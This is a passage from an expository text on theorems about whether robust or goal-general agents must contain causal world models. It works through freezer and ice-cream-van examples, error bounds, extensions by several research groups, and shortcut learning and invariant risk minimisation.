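An observer can use the freezer agent's reports to find out what the agent knows about power cuts. The observer knows the payoff rule but not the probabilities. Suppose the agent reports "melted" when it hears that someone has cut the power. This shows only that melting is more likely than not after a power cut. To find the probability of melting, the observer mixes two interventions. With probability q, the observer applies do(X=1), which cuts the power, and with probability 1 − q, do(Y=0), which fills the freezer with frozen tubs.

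The ice cream has melted only if the power cut came up and then did its work, so the probability of melting is q × P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). When q is small, a perfect agent reports "frozen". As q rises, it switches to "melted" when that product passes one half. If the switch comes at q = 0.625, then

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

Now the observer tells the agent that someone has made sure the power stays on, which is do(X=0). The agent reports "frozen", so the observer mixes in do(Y=1), which fills the freezer with melted tubs. If do(X=0) happens with probability q and do(Y=1) happens otherwise, the ice cream is frozen with probability q × P(Y=0 | do(X=0)). The agent switches to "melted" when this probability falls below 0.5. If it switches at about q = 0.556, then P(Y=0 | do(X=0)) = 0.5 / 0.556 ≈ 0.9, so the ice cream melts with probability 0.1 when the power stays on.

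The probability of melting is therefore 0.8 with the power cut and 0.1 with it on, so X affects Y. If both experiments had given the same probability, X would have no effect on Y. The switch points aren't directly comparable, because the two experiments mix in different things.

One number is still missing, which is how often the power fails when nobody interferes. The observer can get it by mixing "leave everything alone" with melted tubs. All three experiments fit in a table:

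| With probability q | Otherwise | Agent switches at q = | Probability of melting under the first intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Frozen tubs | 0.625 | 0.80 |
| Keep the power on | Melted tubs | 0.556 | 0.10 |
| Leave everything alone | Melted tubs | 0.725 | 0.31 |

If the power fails with probability p, then 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.31, which gives p = 0.3. The agent's reports of "melted" or "frozen" have now been enough to determine the whole causal model. The last step assumes that power cuts and melting have no hidden common cause. A heatwave could cause both, in which case it would have to be one of the chance variables.

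For other payoffs the calculation is similar. Let Δ₁ be the expected advantage of one option over another under the intervention of interest, and Δ₀ its advantage under the intervention mixed in. The agent is indifferent when qΔ₁ + (1 − q)Δ₀ = 0, so the switch comes at

q_crit = Δ₀ / (Δ₀ − Δ₁)

In the first experiment, the advantage of "frozen" is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 with the power cut and 1 with the frozen tubs, so q_crit = 1/(1 + 0.6) = 0.625. The observer knows Δ₀ from the payoff rule, finds q_crit by trying many random values of q, and then solves for Δ₁.

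The full proof works backwards from the payoff in the same way, starting with the variables that affect it directly, then moving to their causes, and so on. To find the direct causes of a variable, the observer fixes all the others, changes one of them at a time, and sees whether the recovered probability changes. If a variable has more than two values, a local intervention can merge them into two, so that each experiment leaves only one unknown.

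This example also shows a limit of the method. Suppose power cuts had no effect on the ice cream, but melted ice cream sometimes dripped into the socket and caused a power cut. The agent's payoff depends only on whether the ice cream has melted, so we could learn nothing about the socket from its reports, and Theorem 1 would not apply to the socket.

### How the errors grow

Suppose the agent may fall short of the best possible payoff by up to 0.1. It switches from "frozen" to "melted" at q = 0.625 as before, but the observer can no longer assume that the two options are equally good there. Either could be better by up to 0.1, so the probability that the ice cream has melted is between 0.45 and 0.55. Dividing by 0.625 gives a probability between 0.72 and 0.88 that the ice cream melts after a power cut. By the same reasoning, the probability that it melts with the power on is between 0.01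 and 0.19. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still be sure that power cuts affect the ice cream.

A weak effect is harder to detect. If the ice cream melted 70% of the time even with the power on, the corresponding range would be about 0.63 to 0.77. This overlaps with 0.72 to 0.88, so the observer would have to leave out the arrow.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 simulated environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, both of which could affect the payoff from a yes-or-no decision. The probabilities, payoffs and direction of the arrow between the hidden variables were chosen at random. They think of the hidden variables as diseases that a doctor can treat but not observe, and of the decision as whether to prescribe pain relief. The simulated agent made the better decision unless the worse one was also within the regret bound, in which case it chose between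 them at random.

When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected payoff between the two decisions before any change, the method still found the right arrow in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors seemed to grow less than proportionally with regret.

These are good results for such an error-prone agent, but there were only two possible graphs. Richens and Everitt also calculated the agent's decisions from the true model and added mistakes, rather than training it. The simulation therefore shows that one can recover a causal model from an imperfect robust agent, but not that training would produce such an agent.

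*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a detailed walk-through of the mathematics, argues that Theorem 2 needs three assumptions that Richens and Everitt leave unstated. The agent must still choose without randomness. Its regret must be small for each possible observation, not just on average. Its mistakes must shift its switch points only slightly, so that it doesn't go back and forth between options as q rises.

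The freezer agent can switch back and forth between reports without much harm. With a regret bound of 0.1, it can do so only while q is between about 0.56 and 0.69. The observer tries random values of q and estimates the switch point from the share that get the report "frozen", which must still fall within that range. Regret that is small only on average is a bigger problem, because the agent can still be badly wrong about what to do when it sees something rare.

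### Agents whose actions change the environment

The theorems exclude most of what people usually call acting, since a robot or a driver gets results by changing the environment. Richens and Everitt expected the proofs to extend to such cases, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) provided an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. "Mediation" means that an action affects the payoff through the environment.

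*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a workshop version of the work by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), uses the example of an agent that controls a sprinkler. The agent is rewarded when the grass is wet but penalized for using water. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. The algorithm finds switch points as before and uses them to recover the arrows and probabilities. In one worked example, the switch comes at q = 5/7, from which the algorithm recovers a probability of 0.5 × 7/5 = 0.7.

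The workshop version lists nine conditions. Several are familiar. For example, the observer must know the payoff rule and the full list of variables, and that list must include all common causes. But the agent must also be perfect, and Ceriscioli and Mohan leave imperfect agents, which have some regret, to future work. The observer must also know in advance which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and all the probabilities involved.

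In the sprinkler example, the observer must therefore already know how the sprinkler and the rain together affect the grass. The algorithm then recovers how the month affects the rain. So when an agent changes its environment, the observer has to supply the direct effects of the agent's actions, and the algorithm recovers only the rest of the model. Those direct effects are arguably the most important part of the agent's causal knowledge.

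*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) shows that when several agents share an environment, one robust agent can be enough for an observer to recover the causal model. The observer treats the other agents' decisions as chance variables, then uses the recovered model to calculate the best policies for those agents.

The workshop version also covers tasks with many steps, in which the agent sees only part of the state of the world at each step. The algorithm treats two successive steps as a single graph, which is enough if the rules of the environment never change but can mislead if they do. Irrigation adds almost no moisture to soil that rain has already soaked, so an observer who applied the algorithm to two days in the rainy season would conclude that irrigation does not affect how wet the soil is.

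The number of experiments needed is another obstacle. In the worst case, it grows roughly as n²bⁿ, where n is the number of variables and b is the largest number of values any of them can have. For 20 yes-or-no variables, that is already about 420 million experiments, and each one involves asking the agent about many values of q.

### How many changes the agent must cope with

A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, set it to 0, set it to 1, or flip it. Twenty such variables have 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, before counting mixtures of them. The theorems assume that the agent does well after every combination, and no doctor or AI system has ever shown anything like this.

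Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, but must make good decisions from the first day. Richens and Everitt conclude that the doctor must have a good idea of how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. This follows if the doctor can cope with any change of this kind. A doctor who only has to cope with this one treatment could rely on a short list of instructions from a colleague.

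They acknowledge that the range of changes is a limitation, and they expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have some causal knowledge, though less than a full model. The freezer example supports this. If the agent responds well only to mixtures of power cuts and frozen tubs, the observer can still learn that a power cut melts the ice cream with probability 0.8, but not how often the power fails. How much one can recover in general from a limited set of changes is probably the most important open question for real systems.

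The theorems also imply that an agent with a badly wrong causal model must do badly after at least one of the changes, though that change might never happen.

### How the agent learns of the change

The freezer agent sees nothing, yet its report depends on q because information about the change reaches it from outside the causal graph. Real agents have to notice changes with their own senses, which are part of the same world and can also go wrong.

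Richens and Everitt reply that coping with a known change is strictly easier than coping with an unknown one. If an agent does well after every change without a description of it, the agent would do just as well if it were given the description and ignored it, so the theorem still applies. The theorem also applies to an agent that guesses what has changed and acts on the guess, as long as its regret is small. Any knowledge needed in the easier case is therefore also needed in the harder one.

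This is correct, but it makes the small-regret assumption harder to meet. Without the phone call, the freezer agent would have to make the same report every morning, and it would do badly after many of the changes. An agent can do well after unknown changes only if its observations reveal enough about them in time.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent could work this out for itself. (A POMDP is a decision problem with many steps in which the agent sees only part of the state.) The agent represents each possible change as an intervention on a causal model. It keeps a joint probability distribution over the state of the world and which change has occurred, and uses it to plan. The value of a plan is still a simple enough function of these probabilities for standard planning methods to work. Because the agent starts with a causal model, the paper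 shows how an agent can use one, as in Theorem 3, but is not evidence that an agent must have one.

### Who chooses the variables

The observer also has to decide what the variables are. Richens and Everitt point out that a suitable set always exists, but the observer has to know what it is and be able to describe changes to those variables in terms the agent understands.

Another observer could choose different variables and recover a different graph from the same agent. An observer who asks only about the power and the ice cream could find power → ice cream, while one who also asks about the temperature inside the freezer could find power → temperature → ice cream. Both graphs could be right, but neither shows whether the agent itself divides up the world this way, because the method shows what an agent's choices imply about the causal relations between variables that the observer has picked.

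This is a small problem for a freezer, whose parts are easy to list. It is much harder for a system that takes in images or text, because nobody has a complete list of the variables that affect its payoff.

### Recoverable does not mean used

"Robust agents learn causal world models", by Richens and Everitt, treats the agent as a box that takes in a description of a change to its environment and gives out a policy. It proves that an observer can reconstruct a causal model by asking a robust agent about enough of these changes. Despite the title, the theorems don't show that there is a model inside the agent, and the agent may never do this reconstruction itself.

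Similarly, if a person's choices between bets satisfy certain consistency conditions, economists can construct a utility function that the person acts as if they are maximising. This does not imply that the person has a table of utilities in their head and looks up the largest.

Richens and Everitt's conclusion holds however the agent was built or trained. This generality is a strength, but it also means we can't learn much from the theorems about what happens inside the agent. The theorems apply equally to an agent that simulates the freezer in detail and to one that looks up its answers in a printed list.

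In the freezer example, a list would need only the three switch points 0.625, 0.556 and 0.725 and the reports to make on either side of them. The switch points contain the same information as the three probabilities in the causal model. But to use the list for a different purpose, such as deciding whether to buy a backup generator, an agent would first have to turn the switch points back into probabilities, as the observer does.

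Lists become less plausible as the environment grows. A causal model of 20 yes-or-no variables, each with no more than two direct causes, needs at most 80 probabilities, while a list would have to cover a trillion combinations of interventions. An agent with limited memory would need something far more compact than the list, and a causal model is an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect robust agents to contain something like a causal model, but it is not part of the theorems. It also leaves open whether the information would be stored in one place, where other parts of the agent could use it, or spread throughout the agent.

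For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether an agent itself uses the causal model that can be recovered from its choices. Richens and Everitt note that neural networks now control systems that people don't fully understand, such as the plasma in fusion experiments. If such a controller were robust enough, scientists could use its choices to recover a causal model and learn about plasma.

Richens and Everitt also hope to apply formal definitions of harm, manipulation and intent, which rely on causal models. A recovered model might show that an action would cause harm, but it may not show what the agent intended, which seems to depend on what led it to act.

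### Whether training can supply the model

The theorems are about agents that already cope with changes, not about how to produce one. Richens and Everitt argue that training for reward across many environments gives a system an incentive to learn a causal model, because it can't do well without one. It can then use the model to pursue other goals in the same environment, which might help explain how narrow training leads to broad abilities. But they add that an incentive doesn't make the causal model learnable if the training data don't determine it. For example, a system trained only on the records of shorts and ice creams could not tell which of the three graphs was right without additional assumptions.

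Richens and Everitt conclude that transfer learning, which means applying what a model has learned to new conditions, contains a hidden causal discovery problem. Suppose a model learns from a large set of records to diagnose a disease from a symptom. To cope with later changes to either one, the model has to know whether the disease causes the symptom or the symptom causes the disease, and the records may be consistent with either.

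A little data from the new conditions can help, even if it includes no diagnoses. If an intervention makes the disease rarer and the symptom becomes rarer too, the disease affects the symptom. An agent that can act during training can also learn by trying things and seeing what happens. Richens and Everitt's theorems apply wherever the agent's knowledge comes from, so they are compatible with Pearl's view that passive observation is not enough.

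## What an agent must know to achieve many goals

Richens and Everitt changed the agent's environment while keeping its payoff fixed. Richens and colleagues instead varied the agent's goals within a fixed environment. They proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead to each result.

The theorem bears on an old dispute. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine can react to what it senses without storing a representation of its surroundings. Many later agents are "model-free" in this spirit, with no built-in component that predicts what will happen next. Richens and colleagues conclude that nobody can avoid the work of learning a model this way, because a policy that handles enough goals already contains the information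 in one. (As with changed environments, this doesn't mean that the agent uses the model.)

### Goals, depth and failure rate

At each step the environment is in one of finitely many states. The agent sees the state and picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. These are the transition probabilities, and a world model here means an estimate of all of them. The true probabilities must never change, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other.

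Suppose an agent drives an ice-cream van. When it takes the coast road from the depot, it reaches the beach with probability P and otherwise gets stuck in town. P is one of the transition probabilities.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these sub-goals in a fixed order, and a goal's depth n is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The better option depends on how likely the repair is to work, so the robot's choice reveals something about what it knows about the repair's chances.

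The agent can do worse than the best possible agent, but its failure rate δ limits how much worse. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.6, an agent with δ = 0.5 must achieve it with probability at least 0.3.

### Betting on a count

An observer can find P by giving the van's agent a choice between two tasks. The first is to ring its bell, then take the coast road from the depot 25 times and reach the beach on at most k of those trips. The second is to sound its horn, then make the same 25 trips and reach the beach on more than k of them. There is no time limit, and the van can always get back to the depot for another try.

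The agent has no control over how many trips succeed. All it can do is pick the likelier task, so its first action is a bet on the number of arrivals. The observer tries different values of k and notes where the agent switches from the horn to the bell. If P = 0.8, the important values are these:

| k | P(at most k arrivals) | P(more than k arrivals) | Perfect agent | Agent with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
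| 18 | 0.22 | 0.78 | Horn | Horn |
| 19 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Horn | Either |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Bell | Either |
| 21 | 0.77 | 0.23 | Bell | Bell |

The observer takes the smallest k at which the agent rings the bell, subtracts a half and divides by the number of trips. A perfect agent switches at 20, which gives an estimate of 19.5/25 = 0.78. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch anywhere from 19 to 21, so the estimate would be between 0.74 and 0.82. The observer needs to see only the agent's first action, and never has to watch the van make a trip.

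The number k plays the same role here as the probability q in the freezer example. By varying k, the observer can get a number out of a series of either-or choices.

Each trip has two sub-goals, taking the road and then arriving or failing to arrive. The bell or horn at the start adds one more, so 25 trips make a goal of depth 2 × 25 + 1 = 51.

### How accurate the model has to be

Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate P̂ always satisfies

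|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and n = 51, a perfect agent gives an error of at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. With δ = 0.5, the limit rises to √(0.5/25) ≈ 0.14. Deeper goals bring it down again:

| Failure rate δ | Largest error at depth 51 | Largest error at depth 501 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

So an agent that is a tenth as likely as the best possible agent to succeed at goals of depth 501 must have a model as accurate, by this measure, as that of a perfect agent at goals of depth 51. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than the formula implies, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

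Rare events are an exception. If a road floods one day in 100, the largest error for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.02. That is twice the probability of a flood, so the agent doesn't need to know that the road ever floods.

The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only about n either-or goals for each combination of state, action and next state. An agent that learned to do well on these simple goals would have enough information to plan for any other goal in the same environment. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could help explain how language models acquire abilities that nobody trained them for, but the theorem doesn't establish that training works this way.

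The method can also recover mistaken beliefs. If we assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, which may be wrong, the same bets reveal that model. A van agent that believes the coast road works 90% of the time would switch at k = 23, and the observer would calculate 22.5/25 = 0.90 whatever the true figure.

### Looking only one step ahead

An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model. If its goal is to be at the beach at the next step, it only needs to know which road is more likely to get it there. It makes the same choice whether the roads' probabilities of success are 0.8 and 0.6 or 0.3 and 0.1.

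Richens and colleagues proved that we can learn nothing about the size of any single transition probability from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate goals, even if it is perfect at them. Whatever the agent chooses, its choices would be optimal in a world where all its actions have the same effects, and in that world the probability of reaching the beach could be anything from 0 to 1. We can still learn something about how the actions compare, because if the agent chooses the coast road, that road must be at least as good as the alternatives.

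Planning far ahead also doesn't require a full model of the environment if the agent has only one goal. Harwood and colleagues' formula for the information in a single-goal policy holds even if the agent is maximising its reward over an unlimited future. With 20 states and 5 actions, the formula gives about 46 bits, while describing the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent needs a full model only when its goals are varied and take several steps to achieve.

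### An experiment with agents that break the rules

Real agents tend to be good at some goals and hopeless at others. If there is even one goal that an agent has no chance of achieving, its failure rate is 1 and the error bound becomes meaningless. Richens and colleagues therefore tested whether the method still works when the agent does well only on average.

They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which an action could lead to at most five different states. Each agent received between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience produced by random actions. It estimated the transition probabilities from this experience and planned with its estimates. The observer used a simpler version of the method, with weaker guarantees, and saw only the agents' choices. These are the average errors, with ten agents for each amount of experience:

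| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The observer still recovered fairly accurate models from the more experienced agents. Most of the remaining error was probably already in what the agents had learned. Ten thousand steps give an average of 100 observations for each state and action, and when a probability of 0.2 is estimated from 100 observations, the estimate is typically off by about 0.03.

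But these agents had a world model by design. The experiment shows that an observer can recover that model by asking about goals, even when the agent is unreliable. Testing the method on model-free agents would have been more interesting, since they supposedly do without a model.

### Agents that choose at random

The 2025 theorem requires an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation, but many trained agents choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these agents, provided that δ is below one half. An agent that chose between the bell and the horn by tossing a fair coin would succeed half the time. Even measured against an agent that always succeeds, its failure rate would be at most one half, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the road.

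The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. For P = 0.5 and 25 trips, the error bound is about 0.18 when δ = 0 and 0.28 when δ = 0.4, compared with 0.10 and 0.13 in the original theorem. Some of this difference must come from a looser proof, because an agent with δ = 0 can choose at random only when the two tasks are equally likely to succeed.

Cifuentes also found a much smaller set of goals that is sufficient. "At most 20 arrivals in 25 trips" looks like a simple goal, but in the formal language it is a list of every order in which the successes and failures could come. Cifuentes instead compares a run of successes with a run of failures. Suppose the agent would rather bet on four failed trips in a row than on one successful trip, but prefers one successful trip to five failures in a row. Then

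(1 − P)⁴ ≥ P ≥ (1 − P)⁵

which puts P between about 0.245 and 0.276. These two choices alone determine P quite precisely. In general the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

### Agents that see only part of the world

Cifuentes proved that the result for random policies holds even if the agent cannot see which state it is in. Oddly, this includes an agent that sees nothing at all. The van could wander at random without any information about its location, and it would eventually take the coast road from the depot 25 times. Wandering is an optimal way to carry out either task because there is no time limit. The agent needs its knowledge of P only once, to choose between the bell and the horn, and it may never find out whether it won the bet.

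The result depends on goals that refer to the true state of the world. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. The theorem might also be false if the agent were penalized for being slow.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, takes a more natural approach and asks about the agent's predictions of its own future observations. The observer names a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as seeing the sea after two left turns. The agent bets on whether that result would follow. A fair bet reveals only whether the agent thinks the result more likely than not, and Nayebi proved that no number of such bets will in general reveal the probabilities themselves. So the observer adds a yardstick again. The agent can either bet on the result or take a lottery ticket with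 a known chance of winning, and the observer varies that chance. With K different tickets and an average regret of δ, the average squared error is at most

2δ + 1/(4K²)

Ten tickets and a perfect agent give a typical error of at most 0.05. If the average regret is 0.01, this rises to 0.15.

Nayebi also proved that agents like this need memory. Suppose an agent can see only that the freezer's light is on. If the power failed during the night, the ice cream has melted with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.2. An agent that remembers nothing about the night must treat both kinds of morning alike. If they are equally common, it will report correctly whether the ice cream has melted half the time, while an agent that remembers can be right 80% of the time. The regret of the agent without memory, as a fraction of the best possible success rate, is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375. Any agent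 with a lower regret must therefore store something that differs between the two kinds of morning.

The agent needs to store only what affects its predictions. If two hidden mechanisms would always produce the same observations, whatever the agent does, it can succeed without knowing which one is real.

### Average performance

For agents that see everything, Nayebi replaced the worst-case failure rate with an average over all the bets, and also allowed random choices. This works because the mistakes that shift the observer's estimate most also give the agent the most regret. In the van example, an agent that sounds the horn at k = 21 picks a task with a 23% chance of success over one with 77%, a regret of 0.69. The same mistake at k = 20 has a regret of only 0.27 and shifts the observer's estimate slightly. An agent with low average regret can't make many high-regret mistakes, so its switch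 points must on average be close to the right ones.

This helps explain why recovery worked in the 2025 experiment, although the guarantees are loose. With 2,500 trips for each bet and an average regret of 0.02, one version of Nayebi's bound allows an average error of about 0.065. Even when the average error is small, the error in any one transition probability can be large, which is a problem if that transition is the one that matters.

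### Agents that are good only in places

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise a theoretical objection to the assumption of uniform competence. They prove that if an agent is imperfect, and its goal and the current state fully determine its choices, then no limit below 1 on its failure rate can hold for goals of every depth. Small shortcomings compound, so an agent that is 99% as likely as the best one to complete each of 100 similar steps is only about 37% as likely to complete them all. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix the depth in advance, but it makes their assumption less plausible for the long goals that would give the most accurate models.

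The original guarantee also becomes uninformative about the whole environment if the agent does badly enough in one part of it. If the van's agent knows the coast road well but always fails on the mountain road, its worst-case failure rate is 1 and the theorem gives no information about either road. Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. For transitions that pass the test, they prove an error bound that shrinks as 1/n when δ is small. In their experiments with goals of depth 100, this bound was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the bound of Richens and colleagues.

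However, the test requires the true transition probability, or a very good estimate of it, because a transition passes only if its true probability falls within the range that the agent's choices imply. Someone who already knows the environment can use the test to find out where an agent is trustworthy, but the test doesn't provide a way to learn about the environment from the agent. Lu and colleagues accept this limitation. They also proved that behaviour alone can be misleading where an agent does badly. For any set of goals that the agent handles poorly, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

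They tried the method in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent took a nearly optimal route between them. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it often got stuck going in circles. These agents, too, planned with an explicit model, so the maze result is evidence that the test can find the reliable parts of a model that is known to exist.

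Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. An affordance is an action that will have its intended result in the current situation. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot whose hand is next to the block, but not for one across the room. Khetarpal and colleagues proved that an agent that achieves a set of aims expressed in language must have a predictive model of the relevant states and actions, but need not model every other state and action. They also built robot planners that used a language model to pick out promising actions and predict their results. These planners searched through fewer options and earned higher rewards than planners with a full world model.

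A partial model can make an agent plan badly if it steers the agent toward the wrong actions. In a block-stacking task, Khetarpal and colleagues gave a planner a perfect simulator but deliberately faulty information about which actions were worth considering. With a limited search budget, the planner failed badly because it rarely simulated the actions it needed.

### Which causal facts the agent must know

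Transition probabilities count as causal knowledge only if choosing action a amounts to the intervention do(A = a), an assumption Nayebi states. If the two differ slightly, the difference adds to the error in the recovered model.

The assumption can fail when something outside the recorded state influences both the choice and the result. Suppose the van takes the coast road only when the traffic report on the radio is good, and the state doesn't include the report. A larger share of its coast-road trips will reach the beach than if somebody ordered it to take that road every day. The 2025 theorem covers fully observed environments, where the state would include the report, so the problem would not arise.

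Given this assumption, an agent that can achieve many goals must know the effects of its own actions. This is causal knowledge at the second of Pearl's three levels, well beyond recognising correlations, but it leaves out two important things.

One is the direction of causation between variables at the same moment. Suppose when the van reaches the beach, there is both a traffic jam and a queue for ice cream on 40% of days, neither on 40%, only a jam on 10% and only a queue on 10%. Jams might cause queues, because bored drivers get out and buy ice cream, or queues might cause jams, because they spill onto the road. Both explanations give the same transition probabilities, so the agent can plan its trips perfectly without knowing which is true.

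Now the police close the road to other traffic, and there are no more jams. The probability of a queue falls to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if jams cause queues, but stays at 0.5 if queues cause jams. An agent that has to cope with this change needs to know which causes which. If the agent could clear the road itself, it would also need to know the effect on the queue, but clearing the road would then be one of its actions and the effect would be among the transition probabilities. The theorem covers interventions that the agent can carry out, so it doesn't cover the police closing the road.

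Richens and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. They do not settle how much causal information the transition probabilities contain. When one thing takes a full time step to influence another, the transition probabilities will usually reflect some of that influence. For example, they would show it if a jam now makes a queue more likely an hour later.

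The other omission is counterfactuals. Nayebi shows this with two models built like Bareinboim and colleagues' two versions of a drug trial, except that an agent chooses the action A, either 0 or 1. U is a hidden fair coin flip, also 0 or 1. In one model, the next state is U. In the other, it is A xor U, which is 1 if exactly one of A and U is 1.

Suppose A is 0 if the van takes the coast road and 1 if it takes the inland road, and the next state is 1 if the van reaches the beach. In the first model, the coin decides whether the beach is open that day, and both roads lead there. In the second, the beach is always open but one of the two roads is blocked, and the coin decides which.

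| Question | Next state = U | Next state = A xor U |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the van to arrive by the coast road? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| How likely is it to arrive by the inland road? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It took the coast road and arrived. Would it have arrived by the inland road? | Certainly | Certainly not |

If the coin is flipped again for every trip, no goal about future trips depends on which model is right. An agent that was perfect at all these goals would make the same choices under either model, so an observer couldn't tell from those choices what would have happened on the other road. The exception is a world without chance, where each action in each state has only one possible result. In that world, an agent that knows the transition probabilities also knows what every alternative action would have led to.

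### From immediate goals to changed environments

These results put an agent's abilities in a rough order of how much causal knowledge they require:

| What the agent can do | What its choices reveal | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve any immediate goal | Which action is at least as good as the others for each result | How likely any particular result is |
| Achieve many goals of several steps | How likely each action is to lead to each next state | Causal direction between variables at the same moment, and counterfactuals |
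| Do well after a large range of changes to the environment | The causal graph and probabilities for everything upstream of the payoff | Counterfactuals in general, and anything that doesn't affect the payoff |

Richens and colleagues think there may be a version of Pearl's hierarchy for agents, in which different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge. It would not match Pearl's three levels exactly, since every row of this table concerns interventions. The range of interventions the agent must understand grows from row to row. In the first row it only has to rank its own actions, while in the last it must know the effects of changes that other people or nature might make.

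The table also makes the step from many goals to changed environments look simpler than it is. Richens and Everitt's original theorem excludes decisions that affect the environment, so an agent could satisfy it without knowing anything about driving a van. Ceriscioli and Mohan's extension requires the observer to supply the direct effects of the agent's actions, which are what the theorem about many goals recovers. An agent that had to pursue many goals and cope with many changes would need both kinds of knowledge, but nobody has yet proved a single theorem that covers such an agent.

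## Does success require causal knowledge, or do correlations suffice?

The theorems about changed environments and varied goals assume an agent that can already cope with a huge range of them. Most machine learning systems do one job in conditions much like those of their training. Correlations may be enough for them, as they are for the seller who decides whether to get a cone ready by looking at the man's clothes.

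### Looking instead of modelling

Brooks took the sceptical view furthest, arguing that the world is its own best model and building robots that ran on simple links between sensing and acting. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study of the argument, quotes him as noting that critics often accused him of wanting no representation at all. He was objecting more narrowly to traditional AI's assumption that a machine must have an objective model of the world that tracks each object over time as a separate entry.

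The argument works well for keeping a van on the road. The driver can watch the kerb and correct each mistake without a theory of the ice, wind or flat tyre that caused it. It works less well for deciding in the evening how much ice cream to load for the next day, because there is no feedback yet to correct the decision. Even on the road, the links between sensing and action have to connect the right things. Brooks could choose these links himself, so he supplied some of the causal knowledge. In a trained system, training has to find the links, and it often finds ones that work for the wrong reason.

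### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails in harder conditions. An image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they stand on, then miss a cow on a beach. Another classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for example by a metal token on the scans, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital, while learning very little about pneumonia itself.

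A standard test can't reveal that a model relies on a correlation that fails elsewhere, because the training and test sets are random splits of the same data and share the same correlations. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network could sort these pictures correctly by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. The training data fit the shape and location rules equally well, so the network's design determined which one it learned.

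The pneumonia classifier is a problem for the selection argument because it succeeded by the standard its makers were using. Selection favours causal knowledge only if shortcuts fail during selection. Geirhos and colleagues think shortcuts often won't fail, since even very large datasets usually contain many of them. Animals take shortcuts too. Rats that seemed to navigate a maze by colour were actually smelling the paint.

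### Keeping only what stays the same

If shortcuts are correlations that change from place to place, one remedy is to train on data from several places and keep the correlations that hold in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is based on this idea. A network turns the raw data into features, and a simple classifier uses them to make a prediction. IRM searches for features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain, meaning every place or set of conditions that supplied data.

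Suppose the man in shorts has a cousin with identical habits in a town where the sun shines on 20% of days. Both men buy ice cream on 60% of sunny days. The man buys ice cream on 50% of the days he wears shorts, but his cousin does so on only 35%, because the cousin's days in shorts are less often sunny. IRM should therefore keep the sun as a feature and drop the shorts.

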